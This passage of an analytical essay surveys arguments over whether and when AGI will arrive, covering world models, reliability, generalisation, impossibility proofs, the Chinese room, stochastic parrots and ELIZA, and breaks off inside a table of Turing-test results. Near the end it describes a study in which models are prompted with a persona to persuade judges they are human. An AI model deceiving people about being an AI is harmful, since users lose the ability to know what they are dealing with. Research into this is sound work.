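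Training a model on video is harder than training one on text. A language model predicts the next token from a fixed list, so it can give each one a probability. There is no such list of possible next frames in a video. A network that tries to predict every pixel must also predict many irrelevant details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

LeCun's proposed solution is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One part of the network turns a scene into a shorter description, and another predicts the description of what comes next. The network can then ignore details such as moving leaves and still predict that a car will stop. If the system also takes its own possible actions into account, it can compare their likely results before choosing one.

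Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs is betting $1.03 billion on this approach. It also reports that preprints by researchers close to LeCun, released in late May 2026, support JEPA's training target but show that current models are still brittle. The money lets LeCun test his idea on a large scale, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

Brooks agrees that the physical world is the hard part, but he doubts much of the work on world models. He complains that people use the term to mean whatever suits them. Some hope to learn a world model by having agents play video games, but he thinks it would make more sense to look at the source code, because each game already contains a world model that programmers wrote by hand.

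Brooks's deeper objection is that robot training neglects bodies. He distinguishes a situated machine, which responds to what is happening around it, from an embodied one, which also deals with forces and gets immediate feedback from its own movements. A talking robot face can be situated without being embodied in any important sense. Brooks thinks current training methods try to remove the effects of force and inertia, so that robots become "apps with legs and arms". A four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar handle and close it safely, but Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

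Some optimists answer that AGI does not need hands. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for instance, covers only occupations that are mostly non-physical. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do much else. An LLM can use other software for tasks it does poorly. In people, brain damage can destroy language and leave mathematics and chess intact, but Agüera y Arcas thinks LLMs have no such separation between language and reasoning.

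Brooks's evidence is therefore strong if human-level AI must be able to do manual work, and much weaker if it only has to do desk work. LeCun's claim is broader, because planning any action requires some idea of its consequences. But models succeed at long programming tasks, which shows that they can plan in at least one domain without having learned from video or from having a body.

### Reliability over long work

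Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing the job is p¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 37% if p is 99.9%, and almost zero if p is 99%.

Brooks traces the errors to next-word prediction, which teaches a model to produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. He once asked ChatGPT for help adapting a program to Apple's M1 chips, and it gave him detailed instructions that used functions Apple had never written. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks penalizes such mistakes, but only if a program can detect them. Brooks thinks further training won't necessarily help and the real progress will come from software that surrounds a model and restricts what it can do. He considers coding assistants a good example.

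Karpathy's change of mind about those assistants is some of the best evidence that a gap can close quickly. In October 2025 he said that the industry was pretending its agents were amazing when their output was "slop". By 26 December he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). In spring 2026 he told an audience that LLMs had become "a new programmable layer for digital work" (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). In May he joined Anthropic to set up a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training (The Decoder, *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*). None of this is a new forecast, because his October estimate of a decade also covered continual learning and other weaknesses.

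The calculation above is too pessimistic if a model can correct itself. A model that gets 99% of steps right but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy. Patel finds that models seem most intelligent when they notice that an approach is wrong and go back. The lengthening time horizons that METR measures suggest that models are making fewer errors, recovering from more of them, or both.

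AI agents have more trouble correcting their own mistakes in messy work than in programming, because an agent that runs a shop may not find out for weeks that it has chosen a bad supplier. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes attempts to measure this difference, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concluded in July 2026 that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, and called the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

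Human help can also hide a lack of reliability. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up until stationary taxis were blocking junctions. Brooks infers that Waymo did not have enough people on duty. On an ordinary day, passengers would hardly have noticed that the cars depended on human help.

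### Generalisation to unfamiliar problems

Generalisation here means the ability to solve problems unlike those in the training data. A model can be good at thousands of tasks without generalising well if its developers trained it on similar tasks.

In Patel's interview, Karpathy says that agents are not very good at going beyond what is on the internet. He thinks they may know too much. Pre-training gives a network many facts and general methods of solving problems, and the network sometimes relies too heavily on the facts. Karpathy would like researchers to remove some of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of reasoning methods, which is difficult because the same weights hold both. Such a core would be much closer to the compact system Bach has in mind.

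The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols that a program can manipulate according to exact rules. Given the rule "if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C", such a program can reason correctly about words that are new to it. A network that learned the pattern from examples may get familiar cases right but fail on unfamiliar ones.

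In an early 2023 exchange with Grady Booch of IBM, Marcus said that AI lacked new ideas and large databases of knowledge that machines can interpret. He complained that systems at the time could not even check their output against Wikipedia. He also regards LLMs as a mere approximation to intelligence, but one can reject that judgement and still think that explicit rules would help.

Developers have since moved towards what Marcus wanted by letting models search the web, run code and submit proofs to a program that checks them. His supporters can say that LLMs improved because developers connected them to symbolic tools. Optimists can reply that an ordinary neural network learned to use those tools without anyone building in the explicit models of the world that Marcus thought necessary. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the success of tool-using models does not settle the argument.

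The optimists' best evidence that models can generalise is that they have solved mathematical problems nobody had solved before. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, also rose steeply during 2026. It is no longer plausible that models can only repeat solutions from their training data. But mathematics has an enormous literature and exact ways to check answers, so the mathematical results are weaker evidence of ability in fields that have neither. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra was faster than him but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. That is one person's impression, and a model that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions of AGI.

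### How slowly the gaps would have to close

An argument that AGI is far away has to show that these gaps are real and will take a long time to close. There is plenty of evidence that some are real. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, training sets are thousands of times larger than what a person hears or reads, and robots cannot do what young children do. There is much less evidence about how long the gaps will take to close.

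Karpathy's estimate of a decade is an example. When Patel asked why the work would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and when he averaged that out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me." An experienced researcher's intuition deserves some weight, but two months later he had changed his mind about coding agents.

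In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the version behind today's networks in 1960, but neural networks did not become the dominant method for image recognition until 2012. Widespread deployment then typically takes another twenty years or more, even for software.

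This is a useful warning against expecting a breakthrough on schedule, but the ten to twenty years begin when somebody first has the idea, which may already have happened. In 2018 Brooks himself predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published papers on it. He was right. LLMs became the next big thing in 2023, six years after the transformer paper. The idea needed for continual learning could also already be in a paper few people have read.

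In his 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks argued that an AGI would have to be able to drive. A leading developer expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off. He had given the year 2200 in a survey and later preferred 2300. His argument assumes that an AGI must be able to do everything a person can. Models have since solved famous problems in mathematics without being able to drive a car, so progress in driving is a poor guide to when machines will be able to do office work.

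People who agree about which abilities are missing can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Marcus and Booch both listed common sense, reasoning and an understanding of causes among the unsolved problems. Marcus thought AGI would quite possibly come before 2100, while Booch expected it to take a few generations. Marcus pointed out that biologists moved quickly once they had the right idea. Oswald Avery identified DNA as the material of genes in 1944, and Watson and Crick described its structure nine years later.

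The chance of closing all five gaps depends on whether they are separate problems. Suppose each has an 80% chance of closing within a given period. If they are independent, the chance that all five close is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one discovery would close them all, the chance is 80%. Many optimists expect automated AI research to raise the chance for every gap. Even without that, some of the gaps are probably connected. An agent that kept learning from its own mistakes would become more reliable and need less training data for each new job.

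## The case that the present route cannot work in principle

The critics in the previous section think that researchers may one day supply what is missing. Others argue that computers, or at least machine learning, can never produce AGI. If they are right, trends in test scores can't help us predict when AGI will arrive. But their claim is hard to prove, because they must rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

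### Dreyfus on skill, rules and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early argument of this kind. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and he expanded his critical report into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) retells and defends the argument.

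AI researchers at that time mostly wrote explicit rules for a program to follow. Dreyfus replied that much human knowledge is tacit. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar left, and stays upright by riding a series of small curves. For a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not improve anyone's riding. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that expertise in general is like this. In their view, beginners follow rules but experts mostly do not, and experts who try to state what they do usually describe a less skilled performance. A program built from those statements would therefore perform worse than the experts.

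Learning from examples greatly weakens this argument. A neural network can learn to tell cats from dogs by training on labelled pictures, without anyone listing the differences. AlphaGo learned from 150,000 games by competent players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. Go experts can often say only that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo beat one of the best of them. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge. According to his *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, suggested that Dreyfus should have named his book after rule-based systems without learning.

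Dreyfus also argued that computers cannot be intelligent because they have no body, childhood or culture, and Fjelland thinks this argument still holds. A Go board is a small, idealised world with fixed rules, whereas the meaning of an ordinary situation depends on its context. In an example Fjelland borrows from the writer Theodore Roszak, a skilled psychiatrist's patients have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of people who want to hurt them, and they all keep getting worse. The reason becomes clear only when we learn that the psychiatrist's office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. The example shows that context matters, but also that a few words can supply it. Fjelland would answer that the words work because the reader already lives in the human world. The sociologist Harry Collins has developed the cultural side of this argument.

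Fjelland's most specific claim is that computers cannot find out what causes what, because they are not in the world and so cannot act on it. If A and B are correlated, the correlation alone cannot show which causes the other. To find out, one has to change A and see what happens to B. Most systems in 2020 could not do this, but an agent that changes one line of a program and reruns the tests is finding causes by intervening. People also learn about many causes without doing experiments of their own. Fjelland himself points out that researchers had to study smoking and lung cancer through correlations, because they could not wait decades for a trial.

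Some of Fjelland's other evidence is out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual prize for human-like conversation five times, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It called the question dumb but could not explain why, which he said any child could do. Current language models can explain it easily. By 2024 he had seen ChatGPT but still held his view, writing that its weaknesses were those Dreyfus had identified fifty years earlier. His example was knowing how long to pause in a conversation, which depends on whether one is at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner.

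Whether a machine needs a body and a childhood to do intellectual work is now largely an empirical question. Robots' clumsiness supports Dreyfus on manual skill, but LLMs have progressed in mathematics and programming without a body or a childhood, which counts against him. One can still argue, as the philosopher John Searle did, that such a machine would not really understand anything, but that is a different claim from saying it could not do the work.

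### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Dreyfus offered no proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person must exist, but they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

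They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, a source that produces each possible sample with a fixed probability. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

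Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of guessing at random. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

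Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps when n is 100. If the number of steps doubles with every extra bit, the method needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Strictly, van Rooij and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

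The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

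1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give that method the data from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

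Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously.

### What survives Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in van Rooij and colleagues' proof where it switches from human data to the puzzle's data. They introduce D as a record of what people do, but in the proof D can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

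Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the same proof to image recognition. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. A neural network did that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

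Practical learning methods succeed because they have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, limits the theorem to learning "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions, but nobody has proved that the right ones for AGI exist or that anyone will find them.

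Van Rooij and colleagues could not repair the proof just by showing that human behaviour contains some patterns that nobody can learn. It probably does contain such patterns. For example, a person with pen and paper can encrypt a message using a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But other people couldn't predict it either, so failing to predict it is no obstacle to matching human intelligence. A repair would need an unlearnable pattern that matters for matching human intelligence, and a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy thinks both would be very hard to supply.

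Language models create a further difficulty for the proof. If we treat the text so far as the situation and the next word as the behaviour, these models predict behaviour far better than chance. This does not strictly refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such systems are wrong in exponentially many situations. But their condition weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a model could meet it while failing in a vast number of situations that almost never arise.

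No learning method works on every kind of data. That part of the argument still holds, but computer scientists have known it since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. Even a repaired proof would cover only attempts to copy human behaviour from samples. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks instead rewards correct results, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way.

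### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach an even stronger conclusion by a different route. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that nobody can model a system such as the human mind mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. When the book first came out, they said that no machine could even rival a crow's intelligence, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022).

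Their argument starts from the fact that a computer can only run algorithms, and they hold that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. To build a machine with human intelligence, engineers would therefore need an adequate model of the system that produces intelligence in humans. That system is complex in a technical sense. It constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, its parts change how they affect one another, and it has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes, so engineers will never have the model they need.

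Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put this in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over all individuals. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round:

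(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, so his money shrinks by about 5% a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents. The average is therefore a very poor prediction of that player's future.

They argue that machine learning faces a similar danger. A low error rate in training predicts how a model will do later only if the later situations come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations that the training data do not cover, so good results in training do not guarantee good results afterward.

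This is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a model will fail. People have no guarantee either when they meet something new. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds well to such situations without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. They then need to explain why only a brain can have it. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't explain this, since Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system.

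Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer the claim that a computer could simulate a brain. The claim relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. They add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one brain's path through life and could not predict an open-ended world. This last reply concedes too much, because a human brain can't predict such a world either, and a working copy of one would be an AGI.

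Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes what nobody can do now from what nobody could ever do. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody could ever model complex systems fully, but they show at most that nobody can do it with existing mathematics. Alan Turing proved a limit of the stronger kind when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and they rely partly on the opinion of eminent physicists that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen.

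Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires a perfect model. A self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Engineers build steam engines without being able to analyse them completely. Evolution is perhaps the best counterexample, because it produced human brains without any model of them. Training is similar, since developers do not need to understand the network it produces. Landgrebe and Smith say that networks produced by training cannot capture a whole complex system, but they again rely on the argument about changing distributions.

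Landgrebe and Smith's more concrete predictions have not done well. In a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes, they say it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though not perfectly. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on sequences of text absent from their training material, but a new proof of an open mathematical problem is such a sequence. They also criticize the benchmarks that seem to show progress, but concede that a faulty benchmark is no evidence that AGI is impossible.

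### Deutsch's missing philosophy, and Goertzel's reply

The physicist David Deutsch, after whom the simulation principle is named, thinks that AGI must be possible because brains obey the laws of physics. But in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in Aeon, he argued that nobody would build it without a breakthrough in philosophy, because programmers cannot write a program that creates new explanations until somebody explains how people do it.

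Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, not by deriving them from repeated observations. For decades, every calendar Deutsch saw gave a year beginning with 19. Simple extrapolation would have predicted another 19, but the year 2000 did not surprise him because he knew how calendars work. On this view, a method that only extends patterns in data lacks the essential part of intelligence. Deutsch did not conclude that AGI was necessarily far off, because he thought a single idea might be enough to achieve it.

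Ben Goertzel replied the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed weak hardware, too little funding and the difficulty of making many components work together. In a 2007 passage that Rapaport quotes, he and Cassio Pennachin had already called AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.

Later progress in AI supports Goertzel's point about hardware and money. AI improved enormously once developers had much more of both, and no new theory of knowledge came first. There is less support for his point about components, because most of the gains came from training one general kind of network on a larger scale.

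Deutsch's argument is stronger against pre-training alone than against the methods developers have added since. A model that proposes many proofs while a program rejects the faulty ones is doing something close to guessing and criticising. But the program can only check whether a proof is valid, not whether it explains anything or whether the question was worth asking. Goertzel's complaint that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark is similar to Deutsch's.

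## The case that machine competence is mostly convincing imitation

Many critics make no claim that AGI is impossible. They accept that machines produce impressive results, but they say the results are only imitation, by which they can mean any of three things:

- The machine produces the right words without understanding them.
- It reproduces patterns from its training data, so it will fail where the patterns run out.
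- People are easily convinced, and credit the machine with more ability than it has.

Critics often claim together that machines rely on patterns, that they understand nothing, and that people overrate them. Only the first claim predicts that a machine will do badly at something. A machine could give perfect answers without understanding them, and people can overrate a good machine as easily as a useless one.

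### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, although the story did not say so. Some AI researchers believed that these programs literally understood the stories, and Searle (1980) set out to refute them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

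Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He is given a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape alone, and then a third, with more rules for which symbols to hand back. He does not know that the batches contain background knowledge, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers. In time he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

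The most common reply is that Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still would not know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a stronger version, the virtual mind reply. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will express memories and opinions that come from the program, not from Searle. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, so his failure to understand doesn't show that nobody does. Even if he memorised the rules, there would be two minds in his head, one knowing only English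 and the other only Chinese.

Searle thinks the virtual mind reply begs the question, because the only evidence for a second mind is the good answers, and he and his critics disagree about whether good answers are evidence of understanding. He has a point, since the reply shows only that the room does not prove the program lacks understanding. It does not prove that the program understands. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument is sound.

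In his Chinese room story, Searle grants at the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and this is the most important part for forecasting AGI. He never predicts that the machine will get anything wrong. Some of his critics add that evolution selects for behaviour, so if real understanding made no difference to behaviour, it is hard to see why it evolved. Searle could reply that brains produce the behaviour through understanding, even if a machine can produce it in some other way. But then a lack of understanding would not stop a machine from doing the work.

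### Block's machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

His example is a machine that looks up everything it says. Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that a conversation of limited length can begin with only a finite number of sentences, and each has a finite number of sensible replies. In principle, programmers could write down every sensible conversation of an hour or less. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would pass as an intelligent person for an hour, though all the intelligence would be the programmers'.

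Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the programmers have to prepare for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block only needs the machine to be conceivable, so its size does not refute him. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami objects instead to Block's explanation. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its use of language rather than its inner workings. He compares it to a man who woos a woman by reciting poetry that somebody else is whispering to him.

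The size does matter when people apply the argument to real systems. Llama 3's weights are far too small to hold even its training text in full, let alone every conversation somebody might start. The network may have memorised some passages, but it has to generate most of its replies through some much more compact process. Block's machine gives no reason to think this is the wrong kind of process, though one can still suspect that it is. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

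### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed their own thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

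A notices nothing at first because most of the conversation is small talk. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice. Bender and Koller hold that meaning connects words to something outside language, so no system can learn it from text alone. Because their octopus fails, while the machines of Searle and Block never do, their thought experiment makes a prediction about performance as well as a claim about understanding.

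One reply to the octopus argument is that the octopus has far too little text to learn from. An LLM trains on trillions of words, many by people who were describing the world, and it can give sensible advice about bears. Whether its words mean anything depends on what gives words meaning. Some philosophers think a concept gets its content from its links to other concepts, as "kiwi" is linked to "bird" and "flightless". A model could learn such links from text. Others think the content comes from causal connections to things in the world. Fred Dretske's version requires these connections to have the right history, which a machine could perhaps acquire by learning.

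The best reply is that developers no longer train models on text alone. Many models also take in images, and an agent that runs its own code can read the error message and try again. Searle rejected a similar idea in 1980, arguing that if some of the symbols came from a robot's camera, the man in the room would just have more symbols to shuffle. That argument may defend his claim about understanding, but it doesn't support the prediction that the octopus will give bad advice. The prediction is still plausible for things that nobody has written down and that the model cannot try out, such as how a particular old factory machine sounds just before it jams.

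### Simulated storms and simulated reasoning

Searle points out that no one expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. A simulation, he says, needs only the right input and output and a program in between.

The comparison with a simulated storm works only for some things. We care about a storm because of its water and wind, and a simulation has neither. In other cases, what counts is what the thing does. A program that simulates a chess player makes real chess moves, one that simulates a clerk adding up a bill produces the real total, and an artificial heart pumps real blood.

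The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a general rule. A simulation of X is an X if being an X depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. A storm does not meet this condition, but in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he argues that minds do, so the right computation would be enough for a mind. He also parodies Searle's later claim that programs contain only formal rules and that formal rules are not enough for meaning. A recipe also contains only formal instructions, which are not enough for crumbliness, yet following it produces a crumbly cake. Similarly, a program running on a physical machine is more than a list of rules.

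In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it, and he ties cognition closely to feeling. If he is right about feeling, a computer that simulates a person in pain is not in pain, as Searle says.

Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means getting from premises to a correct conclusion, a good enough simulation does the same thing, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. If it also includes the experience of seeing why the conclusion follows, nobody knows whether a machine could have that experience. An employer or a mathematician who needs the proof can use it either way.

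### What parrots and imitators should get wrong

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. In their account, a language model stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning. Such a system should write fluently on any subject, repeat the prejudices in its data, be right only when the likely words happen to be true, and sound just as confident when it is wrong.

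The parrot comparison fits pre-training better than the training that follows. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks can correct a model's tendency to favor likely wording over correct answers, because it rewards correct answers however unlikely their wording was in the training text.

Marcus makes the narrower prediction that LLMs will have trouble whenever they meet something unlike their training data, a weakness he says he wrote about in 1998. His examples include models that could not label the parts of an elephant and that produced five hands when asked for three. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, quoted by R&D World, he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect". He also expects more data and computing power to bring diminishing returns, and he cites GPT-5 as a disappointment he had predicted.

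If Marcus is right, scores should fall sharply as tasks become less familiar, and almost as sharply for large models as for small ones. Occasional stupid mistakes are weaker evidence for his view, because the optimists expect them too. In the same article Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calls the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but poor at some basic ones, but in spring 2026 he thought he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. He and Marcus mostly agree that models are uneven, but only Brockman expects the gaps to close without a different kind of system.

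Mathematical discoveries rule out the crudest version of the claim, in which a model can only repeat what it has read. A milder version, in which a model succeeds only when it has read something similar, is much harder to test because developers rarely publish their training data. A critic can explain away a success by supposing that the data included similar examples, while an optimist can blame a failure on a shortage of them. For a fair test, researchers have to specify in advance which tasks are unfamiliar. They also have to test people for comparison, since people do worse on unfamiliar problems too.

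### Turing's game, ELIZA and the audience

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The 70% was a separate forecast, though people often quote it as the pass mark.

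The result of this test depends on the judge as well as the machine, and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT soon found out how little it can take to convince a judge. His program ELIZA, described in 1966, looked for keywords in what a person typed and used simple rules to turn the sentence around. If somebody wrote that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. In its best-known script it played a psychotherapist, who can answer almost anything with a question. Weizenbaum was dismayed when people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. ELIZA gave its name to the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because it talks as if it understood.

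Simone Natale, a media historian, takes the idea further in *Deceitful Media* (2021). He argues that illusion has been part of AI since Turing, because designers have always had to think about how users will perceive a machine. He calls most of this illusion "banal deception". People who thank a voice assistant usually know that it is software, but they go along with the pretence because it makes the product easier to use. On this account, the Eliza effect can work on anyone, including people who know about it. Marcus made a related complaint in early 2023, that because LLMs could talk about so much, they gave the illusion of having combined all the parts of a mind.

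### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and then with 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then said which was the human. The software delayed the AI's messages to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type. The 1,023 games analyzed had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

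Some models received the rules, some recent news and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts. They included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention.

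The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50%.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
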